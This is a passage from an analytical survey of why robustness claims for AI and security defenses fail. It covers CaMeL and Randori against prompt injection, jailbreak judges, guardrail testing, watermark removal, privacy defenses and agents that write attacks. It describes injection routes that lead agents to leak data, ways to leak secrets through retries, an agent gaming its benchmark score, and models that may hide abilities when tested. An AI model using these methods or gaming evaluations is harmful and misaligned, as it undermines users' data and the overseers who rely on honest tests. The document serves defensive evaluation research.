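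$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w\cdot x+b,\;z)\,\big|\,z\big]\;\ge\;\ell(w\cdot\mu+b,\;z)$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives the same score for every x. No linear probe trained on the erased activations can have a lower loss than the best constant guess.

The proof does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose the activations are −1 or 1 for one value of the concept and −2 or 2 for the other, each equally often. Both averages are zero, but a classifier that squares the activations can tell the two values apart every time. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so the model may still be able to use the concept.

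Even for linear readers, the proof limits the loss but not the accuracy. Suppose 90% of one group is at −1 and 10% is at 9, and the other group is the mirror image. Both groups average zero, yet guessing a point's group from its sign is right 90% of the time.

### The missing property in seL4

The Spectre attack used timing differences that the confidentiality proof for the seL4 kernel did not cover. These differences arise because a processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts on them early to save time. When this early work involves secret data, its timing can reveal the secret.

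Böhme explains that seL4 would also need a constant-time property, meaning that its running time must not depend on secrets, but this property is hard to specify completely. Forbidding early work that depends on secrets would stop Spectre. Stopping Meltdown, a related attack, requires a separate rule about how often the processor finds data in its cache. Other processor shortcuts, including future ones, may also leak secrets. A threat model can help developers look for missing properties, but Böhme notes that some become visible only after an attack.

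### Prompt-injection defenses that constrain the system

CaMeL, a 2025 defense against prompt injection, limits an agent's actions rather than training a model to recognize attacks. One model, which never receives untrusted text, turns the user's request into a short program that lists the steps to take. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from and checks that record against security policies before the agent acts.

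An injection can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it should not be able to add a new action. This blocks many attacks without any policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that about two thirds of the task and attack combinations in AgentDojo's banking tests required an action that the user's task would never include. The policies matter for the rest, such as when a task already includes a payment and the attacker only needs to change the recipient.

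The policies made CaMeL much less useful. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 task runs without policies and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, completed runs fell from 34 to 18. The policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished, while a few attacks succeeded without them. In one successful attack, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The agent wrote a program that could carry out whichever action the file named, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose the action.

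Garby and colleagues also found leaks in how CaMeL tracks secrets. Suppose a program sends an email only if an account balance is above a certain amount, so that the email reveals something about the balance. CaMeL blocks this program when it is written directly. But it marks a variable as secret only when a step that depends on a secret changes the variable, not when the program skips such a step. A skipped step can reveal just as much, so a program can record whether the balance is above that amount in a variable that CaMeL still treats as public. CaMeL also retries failed programs, and the code that does this is outside the part that tracks secrets. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can leak it bit by bit.

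CaMeL had no theorem about its tracking, so these leaks do not refute one. Its developers called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for later work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that strong guarantees are difficult because CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python that still has hard-to-analyze features. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

Garby and colleagues designed such a language and used a computer proof checker to verify its tracking rules. Their agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 task runs with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its policies. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. In both, the user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file that the attacker had replaced. Randori lets a program declare untrusted data acceptable for a particular use, and the program had done so here. Without this option, the attack failed,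 but the two retested models completed 30 and 26 task runs instead of 36 and 31.

A guarantee for one agent may not carry over to a group. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. One read a database, one sent messages, and the third coordinated them. The coordinator included a summary of the database in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions. An injection in the database could therefore make the messaging agent email job applicants' details to an attacker.

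The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. A developer who saw only the 0.2% could easily have missed the flaw, even though an attack designed to exploit it succeeded.

### Watermarks that nobody can detect without the key

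In 2023 Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir proved that a language model can carry an undetectable watermark. Without the key, no efficient program can tell the watermarked model from the original, even after many queries of the program's choice. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as does most modern cryptography. Undetectability also implies that the watermark does not noticeably lower the quality of the text, because a noticeable drop would make the watermark detectable.

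The proof does not guarantee that the mark survives editing, and undetectability makes one kind of removal possible. Suppose a service lets users supply the beginning of a reply and ask for just the next token. If someone repeats the same request many times, the tokens must appear in nearly the same proportions as without the mark, or the repetition would expose it. A user can therefore build a text one token at a time that is almost the same as unmarked text, and even the holder of the key cannot recognize it. This is slow because it takes one query per token, and a provider can prevent it by not letting users write the start of a reply. The impossibility theorem for watermarks does not assume this kind of access to the model.

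### Whether provable security is oversold

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have long criticized the air of finality with which cryptographers present security proofs. As Böhme recounts, they give examples of incorrect proofs, idealized models, broken assumptions and inadequate definitions. A well-known case is OAEP, a way to prepare messages for encryption. Its designers published a security proof in 1994, and Victor Shoup found a gap in it only years later. Other researchers then proved OAEP secure when used with RSA, its main application, although with a weaker guarantee.

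Defenders of provable security reply that a proof makes its assumptions explicit, so others can check them. The OAEP case also supports this reply, since Shoup could find the gap only because he had an argument to examine. Proof checkers, such as the one Garby and colleagues used, now catch many errors in reasoning, but they cannot detect when a definition leaves something out.

The reply works best for stated assumptions. The distance limit in randomized smoothing and the restriction to linear classifiers in LEACE are part of the theorems, so a careful reader can see what the theorems exclude. But Jin and colleagues describe exact arithmetic as an implicit assumption of the certificates they attacked, and the seL4 proof left out the timing differences that Spectre used. Koblitz and Menezes's warning applies most strongly to unstated assumptions like these, because a reader cannot check an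 assumption nobody has noticed.

None of the attacks described here broke a correct theorem within its assumptions. Better attacks have repeatedly lowered the measured accuracy of defenses that developers had only tested, but they cannot lower a certified accuracy if the proof, the code and the assumptions are right. When Voráček and Hein corrected the arithmetic in randomized smoothing, the certificates for ordinary classifiers barely changed.

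## How success was scored and what a clean result shows

A certificate for an image classifier fails exactly when the label changes. Tests of language models are less clear-cut, because someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful enough to count as a successful attack. Researchers usually leave this decision to a judge, a program that scores each answer and is usually a language model itself. A judge's mistakes can hide a weak defense, but they can also make a defense appear to have failed when the attack produced only a useless answer.

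### Judges that reward useless answers

In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 in 43% of cases. Souly, Lu and colleagues could not reproduce this result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). GPT-4's full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and its answers to a request about bombs contained nothing usable.

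Many judges at the time counted any answer that did not refuse as a success. Souly and colleagues used 17 jailbreaks to collect 1,361 answers from four models, then compared the scores of nine judges with human ratings. Five people rated each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful), and the researchers took the median. The table shows how far some of the judges' scores were from the human ratings on average.

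| Judge | Average difference from human rating |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 |
| GPT-4 with a scale of harmfulness | +0.21 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 |

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order from humans. Souly and colleagues suggest this happened because jailbreaks that overcome refusal often make a model less capable. They tested this on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its refusal training, so jailbreaks could not make it more willing to answer. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusal in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

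StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues built, therefore measures usefulness as well as willingness:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

The first term is 0 if the model refused and 1 otherwise. The other two ratings run from 0 to 1, so an answer with no useful content scores 0, like a refusal.

Even the better judges do badly on difficult answers. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 answers that five attacks had drawn from four open models. The researchers then tested four judges, including HarmBench's, on a subset that was half harmful and half harmless. On average the judges did only slightly better than guessing. The sample was hard by design, because it contained only answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful. It left out the plain refusals that judges usually get right, so the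 result exaggerates how often judges err overall. But the answers a judge marks as harmful are the ones counted as successes in a reported attack success rate.

A panel of judges does not solve the problem. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong.

A judge's false alarms accumulate over many attempts, just as real successes do. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterward.

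A defense can look weaker than it is if it changes a model's answers in ways that lead judges to count failed attacks as successful. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, cite a finding that judges make this mistake more often on models with circuit breakers, a defense that often makes the model produce nonsense when it works. Beyer and colleagues also ran two popular judges on 5.27 million answers. The judges' attack success rates differed by up to 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models.

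### Success rates that measure different things

Some pairs of success rates would not be comparable even with a perfect judge. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) require that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and that the tests measure those quantities accurately.

One paper reported 89% success for a new jailbreak on a Llama-2 chat model, compared with 31% for the gradient search by Andy Zou's team. The new method generated 392 answers to each request and scored the most promising one, while the gradient search got a single answer. If each answer has just a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be harmful. The two figures therefore can't show which method is better.

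Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repeating a prompt succeeds without a jailbreak. They took 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study, sent them unchanged to a small Llama-2 chat model, and collected 50 answers to each at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that other study had reached 88%, with a slightly different judge.

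Part of that 83% comes from prompts that don't clearly ask for anything prohibited. One asks how subscriptions to adult websites work, which the AI companies' policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of ten prompts about political activities clearly asked for something that OpenAI prohibited, so a model that answers the other nine has not necessarily failed.

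A judge can also distort a comparison by making different mistakes on different models. Let α be the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f the share of failed attacks that it marks as successes. The expected measured rate is

$$h\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. On the first model, the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed attacks as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed attacks as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. The models appear to differ by 14 percentage points although attacks succeed equally often on both.

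Technical details can have effects of a similar size. When Beyer and colleagues ran the gradient search on Llama-3.1-8B with different but reasonable choices of chat format, character filter and numerical precision, its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Many test sets are also too small to detect modest differences. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%.

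### Whether the guardrail or the model refused

In a system with a guardrail, a filter placed in front of the model, a refusal can come from either the guardrail or the model. Published results usually credit both kinds to the guardrail. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted them separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. When a guardrail blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message and never calls the model, so the researchers could count the guardrail's refusals by searching for that exact message. They then used a judge to find the model's own refusals among the remaining answers.

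The researchers tested WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text, in front of two open models that accept both text and images. Each test used 100 harmful requests, and they varied what WildGuard read. In one setting, the attacker put the request in an image, and WildGuard read only the placeholder text sent with it. In another, WildGuard read the attacker's text, which disguised the request as a coding task or as formal logic. In the last, the model still received the disguised text, but the researchers gave WildGuard the plain request.

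| What WildGuard read | Blocked by WildGuard | Refused by the model | WildGuard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A deployed guardrail receives the attacker's disguised prompt, not the plain request behind it. Giving WildGuard the plain request lowered the attack success rate from between 25% and 48% to 1%, which a reader would naturally mistake for good detection. Testing on the wrong version is an easy mistake to make, because test code may store only one version of each prompt, or store both without marking which one the attacker sent. Zhang and colleagues examined several other released code bases and found similar risks, but no published result that this error had inflated.

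Measuring how much harm a guardrail prevents requires comparing the guarded model with the same model running alone. The guardrail's share of refusals is not enough, because it includes requests that the model would have refused anyway. In that comparison, WildGuard lowered attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points when it read the disguised text and by 38 to 59 when it read the plain request.

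When a model refuses often, it can also be hard to see that a guardrail does nothing. When 100 requests were placed in images, one of the models refused 91 of them after a text-only guardrail had blocked none. With a guardrail that could read images, all 100 were stopped: the guardrail blocked 99 and the model refused the other one. The difference between the guardrails was obvious on the other model, which answered many such requests. Attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time with no guardrail, 59% and 61% with two text-only guardrails, and 2% with the one that could read images.

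### What an average leaves out

Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to compare attacks input by input rather than by their averages. If two attacks each fool a classifier on a different half of the images, an attacker who tries both always succeeds. In Souly and colleagues' results, the best single jailbreak had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.74 against GPT-4o, but picking the best of 37 jailbreaks for each request raised the average to 0.95.

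Averages also hide the weakest targets. Jung and Szyller deliberately look for these in their audit, which uses mislabeled training images. They first trained a classifier on the original data and picked the images that seemed closest to a boundary between two labels. They then gave each image the label the classifier ranked second and used adversarial training on the altered data.

The planted images made up 1% of the training data, and the classifier learned the wrong label for 67.40% of them. Small changes recovered the true label for 91.10% of those, while an ordinary attack succeeded 36.82% of the time. Half the permitted change or less was enough for 61.13%.

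The auditors changed the training data, which the threat model does not let an attacker do, and chose images that were likely to be easy to flip, so this is not a break in the usual sense. Robust accuracy on ordinary test images was 51.31% with the planted images and 49.43% without them, so the audit did not contradict the kind of claim that was published. Jung and Szyller also audited two certified defenses and never recovered a label within a certified distance.

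Three types of adversarial training all had a robust accuracy of about 50% to 53%, but their recovery rates were 91%, 89% and 64%. This suggests that the audit can reveal differences between defenses that look alike on average. However, each rate counts only the images whose wrong labels the classifier had learned, which were 67%, 81% and 98% of those planted. As a share of all planted images, the recoveries come to about 61%, 71% and 63%, so most of the gap disappears and the order changes.

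### Costs missing from the headline

A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Google's Gemini models, the setup with the best safety score refused 74% to 100% of comparable harmless requests.

Beyer and colleagues found that papers on defenses rarely report fully how much a defense reduces the model's usefulness. Many test only whether the model kept its general abilities, which doesn't show whether it will still answer a harmless question that sounds harmful, such as how to stab a balloon to pop it.

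When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches every attack but also flags 1% of harmless requests. It will flag about 100 harmless requests for each attack. The filter still stops attacks, but a company may have to loosen it or switch it off because of the false alarms. The original success rate would then no longer describe the system people use.

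### The statistics of a clean result

A clean result is a test in which no attack succeeded. Its value as evidence depends on which failure rates a reader is trying to tell apart. Kaur compares a worrying rate, p_u, with a lower and acceptable one, p_s. If the answers to n prompts are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is therefore

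$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}$$

A ratio close to 1 means the clean result is almost equally likely at either rate, so it is very weak evidence for one over the other.

AdvBench, a popular collection of harmful prompts, has 520 entries. If the two rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, Λ is (0.99/0.995)^520, or 0.073, so a clean result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. Kaur expresses this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds of the higher, worrying rate. A clean result provides 3.8 bits for the first pair of rates and 0.4 for the second. A reader who began with even odds would then give the worrying rate a 7% chance in the first case and a 44% chance in the second.

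Rarer failures need much larger tests. This example compares a worrying failure rate with an acceptable rate half as high. A test with no failures cuts the odds of the worrying rate to a tenth of what they were if it has 458 prompts for a worrying rate of 1%, 4,602 for 0.1% or 46,049 for 0.01%.

Even a test with one failure can be evidence that a model's failure rate is low. At a failure rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so getting exactly one is about seven times as likely if the rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%.

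A clean result also puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solving for p gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a method is tested on n prompts and never fails, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 520 prompts without a failure, the exact calculation gives a limit of 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 prompts. After 2,100, the limit is about one in 701.

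These calculations assume independent prompts, but many test sets consist of variations on a few templates. If the prompts come in groups of 25 and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Reports can also be unclear about what was counted. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, and its model card for Claude 2 reported a harmful answer on 4 of the prompts. Users receive individual answers, but a reader can't work out what share of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

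The larger problem is that attackers choose their inputs. The rule of three bounds the failure rate only on prompts drawn at random from the same population as the test, so it doesn't cover an attacker who has found a prompt that works and keeps sending it. Even for ordinary users, the bound holds only if the test prompts resemble theirs. Kaur found that prompts within two popular test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries.

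### When a failed attack is strong evidence

An attacker who adapts also changes what counts as one trial. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the answers so far, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. Let q₁ be the chance that such a campaign succeeds against a weak defense, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a strong one. The likelihood ratio for one failed campaign is

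$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, the ratio is 1/9. One such failure is as strong a piece of evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts when the rival failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. If q₀ is 85% instead, the ratio is 2/3, so the failure is weaker evidence. If the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1 and the failure is no evidence, as with the fixed template that failed on GPT-5 Mini with or without a defense.

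According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2024), a claim has evidence in its favor only to the extent that it has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have exposed a flaw if there was one. If a safety method fails on 1% of prompts, a test of 520 independent prompts has a 99.5% chance of producing at least one failure. If it fails on 0.1%, the chance is only 41%. A clean result therefore means that the claim of a failure rate below 1% has passed a severe test, but the claim of a rate below 0.1% has not.

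Kaur's ratio shows how far a reader should change the odds between two hypotheses. Mayo asks how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, and stresses in *Severe Testing* (2019) that a well-tested claim is not the same as a probable one. Critics dispute the formal measure of severity that Mayo developed with Aris Spanos. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that the measure does not converge as the sample grows unless the threshold for passing depends on the sample size. Despite this objection, a test that could not have found a flaw still provides no evidence that the flaw is absent. Under both approaches, an attack's failure does not count in favor of a defense if the attack would have failed against any defense.

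To find out whether an attack could have exposed a weak defense, researchers can test it on a defense they have deliberately weakened. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) did this for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. Around each test image, they sampled some altered images well inside the permitted distance and others exactly at its edge. They then replaced only the last layer of a defended classifier, training the new layer to separate the two groups without error. Because the images at the edge had a different label from the original, a successful attack was certain to exist. They ran the developers' own attack on this modified classifier. A miss in this test proves that the attack overlooked a real weakness, whereas the warning signs of gradient masking can only suggest that an attack is faulty.

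Zimmermann and colleagues applied this check to published tests of thirteen defenses that stronger attacks had already broken or later broke. In eleven cases, the original attack failed the check because it found the planted weakness less than 95% of the time. One attack found it for only 4% of images, so its failure on any one image was almost no evidence that the image was robust. It did so badly because an error in the test code let parts of the classifier keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected the error and ran the attack for more steps, it found every planted weakness, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

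Two of the thirteen flawed tests still passed the check. In one, the attack worked, but the developers had aimed it at the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct one, so the attack sometimes corrected the classifier's mistake. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore compare each attack with random guessing and adjust the difficulty of the check.

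Deeb and Roger ran a similar check for erasure by hiding birth years in a model and confirming that retraining could recover them. For tests of dangerous abilities, Kaur recommends using a reference model known to have the ability, so that researchers can measure how often their method draws it out. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report the success rate. That rate may overstate the method's chance of exposing the ability in the model under test, which might hide the ability when it detects an evaluation even if the reference model does not.

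## How often claims fail and why the errors repeat

Most of the claims described so far failed because the original test left out something that an attacker could know, use or want. The table groups the main cases by what the test left out. Some cases fit more than one row.

| Left out | Case | Narrower test | Broader test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the defense | Neural-network detector of altered images | 98% accurate | Every attack succeeded |
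| Knowledge of the defense | Meta SecAlign (prompt injection) | 2% of attacks succeeded | 96% |
| Knowledge of the defense | KGW2-SelfHash (text watermark) | Paraphrasing removed almost no marks | Over 80% removed |
| Access | Cygnet (refusal) | Most automated attacks never succeeded | People succeeded on 70.4% of requests |
| Access | RMU (erasure) | 29.9% on biology questions | 61.6% after brief fine-tuning |
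| Budget | Random resizing of images | 32.8% accuracy under attack | 0% |
| Budget | BrowseSafe-Guard (prompt injection) | 1.37% success in one attempt | 84.18% within 64 attempts |
| Aim | Green-list text watermarks | Removal only | Forgery succeeded over 80% of the time |
| Later tools | Fawkes (protective noise) | Misled recognition systems of its day | A newer system could defeat it |
| Scoring | Scots Gaelic jailbreak of GPT-4 | 43% success | Mostly useless answers |
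| Scoring | "Who's Harry Potter" (erasure) | Familiarity score fell by 77% | Trivia scores barely changed |
| Implementation | SABRE (image classifier) | 11% of attacks succeeded | 0% accuracy |
| Implementation | Verified image networks | No permitted change alters the label | Rounding errors contradicted this in 82 of 320 cases |

In nearly every family of methods, developers tested against attackers who did not know about the defense or did not adapt to it. Small budgets and faulty code also recur across families. Other errors depend on the method. Developers testing image classifiers seldom gave the attacker too little access, because the usual threat model included access to the weights. Scoring is a bigger problem for language models than for classifiers. Tools released later matter most for watermarks and protective noise, and forgery threatens only watermarks.

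A stronger attack would have exposed most of these errors, but it would not fix a scoring error. Zhang and colleagues, whose study counted guardrail and model refusals separately, make this distinction. Earlier critics asked whether the attack was strong enough, while Zhang and colleagues ask what a test may give the defense, such as a plain version of a request that the attacker had disguised.

### The missing denominator

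A list of broken defenses cannot show how often defenses fail, because researchers choose targets they expect to break. Publishing habits add to the problem. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether AI agents can break published defenses, explains that academics don't usually consider breaking a single defense a research contribution. Published attack papers therefore tend to break many defenses at once, and someone who examined ten and broke two would have less to publish.

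The 2018 study of image classifiers is more informative because it covered every defense at one conference that claimed white-box robustness and had no certificate. Seven of the nine (78%) relied on masked gradients. Even if those nine were a random sample of all defenses, the 95% confidence interval for the share relying on masked gradients would run from 40% to 97%. The researchers who attacked image generators similarly tested every erasure method they could find, and all seven failed for at least some concepts.

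The talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes a month-long contest in which participants tried to get 50 AI agents to violate their policies. The agents were of the kind people use for sales, shopping or email, and ran on models from ten developers. Participants made more than two million attempts, an average of over 40,000 per agent, and every agent violated its policies at least once. The result refutes any claim that one of these agents never violates its policies, but it does not show how often they do.

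Most published defenses have probably never faced a serious outside attack. Carlini and colleagues found 1,652 papers that might describe defenses for image classifiers, but they count just over thirty peer-reviewed defenses, about 2% of that total, that later work showed to be ineffective. The search misidentified some of the 1,652 papers, so the true share is somewhat higher. A defense may remain unbroken because it is strong or because nobody was interested in attacking it.

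### What the surviving claims have in common

The claims that held were mostly modest or narrow. Both defenses that avoided masked gradients in 2018 used adversarial training. The developers of the better-known one reported from the start that attacks fooled it about half the time. Correct certificates held within their stated limits. The filter that protected a chatbot's secrets only had to block exact copies of a short text.

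Certificates also don't depend on recognizing attacks, and neither do agents that plan their actions before reading untrusted text. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new prompt injections for agents, found that defenses built into the surrounding system were the most robust, ahead of those that rely on prompts, training or filters.

This group is also selective, and weak claims are easier to meet. Most of these methods make a system less accurate or less useful.

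### Privacy defenses repeat the pattern

Researchers made the same mistakes with defenses against privacy attacks such as membership inference, where the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was used to train a model. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) retested five methods on CIFAR-10: four peer-reviewed privacy defenses and a training technique that people sometimes assume protects privacy. They left out several well-known defenses that others had already broken.

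Their attack trains many models with and without a given record and checks which group the target model resembles. Evaluations usually report the share of training records that such an attack identifies while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of other records. For an undefended classifier, that share was 4%. Aerni and colleagues then used 20,000 trained models to measure the risk for each image separately, and the attack identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time.

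They show how misleading an average can be with an absurd "defense" that announces whether one particular record was in the training data and reveals nothing else. For any attack on a dataset D, the true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) satisfy

$$\mathrm{TPR}\le \mathrm{FPR}+\frac{1}{|D|}$$

With 50,000 records, the attacker appears to do at most 0.002 percentage points better than guessing, even though one person has lost all privacy. Adding more records makes the defense look even better.

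Aerni and colleagues next adapted the attack to each of the five methods and aimed it at planted records, chosen to be about as exposed as the most exposed real ones. The measured leakage rose roughly tenfold, and the ranking of the methods changed.

The original evaluations also used weak baselines. DP-SGD, the standard method with a privacy proof, limits how much each record can influence training and adds random noise. None of the five evaluations compared its method with a version of DP-SGD that was more than 80% accurate. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD to match the accuracy of the other methods, which were all at least 88% accurate. This required so little noise that the proof guaranteed almost no privacy, but DP-SGD still protected the planted records better than any of the five methods.

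### Why developers miss their own weaknesses

Developers usually test their own defenses, which can produce many false claims even if everyone is honest. Suppose 100 teams each build a defense and only ten of the defenses work. Each team tests its defense with an attack that exposes a bad defense half the time. The ten good defenses pass, and so do 45 of the 90 bad ones. If teams publish only when the defense passes, 45 of the 55 published claims, or 82%, are wrong.

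A team also has little reason to keep improving an attack that has failed. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) reports that most work on defenses for AI agents still used static tests. Developers who run adaptive tests still choose which attacks to include in the results. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defense for agents, reports that no adaptive attack succeeded on two benchmarks. Its developers also tried *AutoDojo*'s attacks on a third benchmark, AgentDojo. They found that these attacks did little better than the original ones and left them out of the adaptive results. They disclosed this and noted that the finding applied to one combination of attack and model. Readers therefore know that this test was little harder than the original one, but not whether a better attack would have succeeded.

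Reviewers may make the problem worse. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that years of broken defenses have made reviewers so suspicious that a new defense has to look almost perfect. This puts a team that reports many successful attacks at a disadvantage, and the easiest way to report few is to test weakly. Eykholt and colleagues also say that reviewers often reject a defense because they suspect inadequate testing, even without evidence of a flaw, and that this discourages researchers from improving defenses.

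They believe that reviewers are much more lenient toward attacks. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) agrees that attacks are often easier to publish. An attack paper can show that a trusted system fails, but a defense paper has to argue that a method withstands attacks, and a later break may reverse that conclusion. This is compatible with the complaint that breaking a defense brings little reward, because a surprising weakness in a widely used system makes a good paper, while one more break of a little-known defense usually does not. These accounts come from researchers describing their own field, so they are weaker evidence than a study of what reviewers accept.

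### Code that does not run

Checking a defense also requires a working copy of it. Carlini and colleagues ran into this problem when they assembled *AutoAdvExBench*. They started with 612,495 papers, almost everything posted to a large preprint server in ten years. A simple classifier picked out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o narrowed these to 1,652 that might describe defenses. The researchers then looked for public code and checked the remaining papers by hand, leaving 211 that definitely described defenses and differed enough from one another.

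Carlini and colleagues could reproduce only 46 of the 211 papers, or 22%. The code for most of the rest did not run after a few hours of work, often because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. They stress that this does not mean the papers are wrong. However, an outsider would need much more time to check whether they are.

The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, because some papers describe several defenses and some defenses have more than one version. The benchmark also includes 24 exercises from a Google course, whose instructors rewrote real defenses to make the code easy to analyze. For each defense, an AI agent receives the code and 1,000 images and tries to alter the images, within the usual limits, so that accuracy falls below half its normal level.

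In the first version of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real defenses, breaking 11 of 51. It got 31 to run in the form it needed and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and a multi-step attack worked on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have.

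The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defenses. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did nearly as well on the exercises, at 75%, but broke only 13% of the real defenses.

Neither the 37% nor the remaining 63% measures how many of the defenses work. The exercises use ideas from the same literature, so much of the gap probably comes from messy code. But the sample may underrepresent defenses that work, because Carlini and colleagues kept only one or a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, the approach that has held up best. They also warn that a successful attack in the benchmark does not definitively break a defense, because they may have used poor settings or a simplified version of it.

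The scores are also old. The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agents have become much better at programming since 2025, so current ones would very likely score above 37%.

### Agents that write better attacks

*Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to improve attack algorithms. Each agent started with more than 30 published algorithms and their scores. These included the 2023 suffix search and methods derived from it. The agent wrote a new algorithm, tested it with a fixed amount of compute, studied the result and tried again, in some runs about a hundred times.

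One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The researchers tested the algorithms on 40 requests the agents had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing algorithm got 19 past the filter, and the best new one got 32.

In another experiment, the agents developed algorithms for making three small models, unrelated to the final target, produce random strings of tokens. The researchers then used these algorithms on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign to try to make it answer "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. The best new algorithms succeeded in all 50 cases. The best existing one succeeded 82% of the time after automatic tuning, so ordinary tuning would already have exposed much of the weakness.

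The agents mostly recombined known ideas, and they did much worse when they started with only the 2023 algorithm. After one agent ran out of real improvements, it began to game its score by using longer suffixes than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random starting points. Its score on the practice request improved, but its results on new requests did not. All these attacks need the model's weights, so they are most useful against open models and for developers testing their own models.

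*Claudini* concludes that every new defense should at least withstand attacks designed by agents. Such attacks are becoming affordable. In the first *AutoAdvExBench* study, an attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. At those prices, a reviewer or customer could check a claim without publishing the result. But an agent's failure to break a defense is little evidence of robustness unless the agent can break one known to be weak, and the check requires that the defense's code runs.

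### The dispute over worst-case attackers

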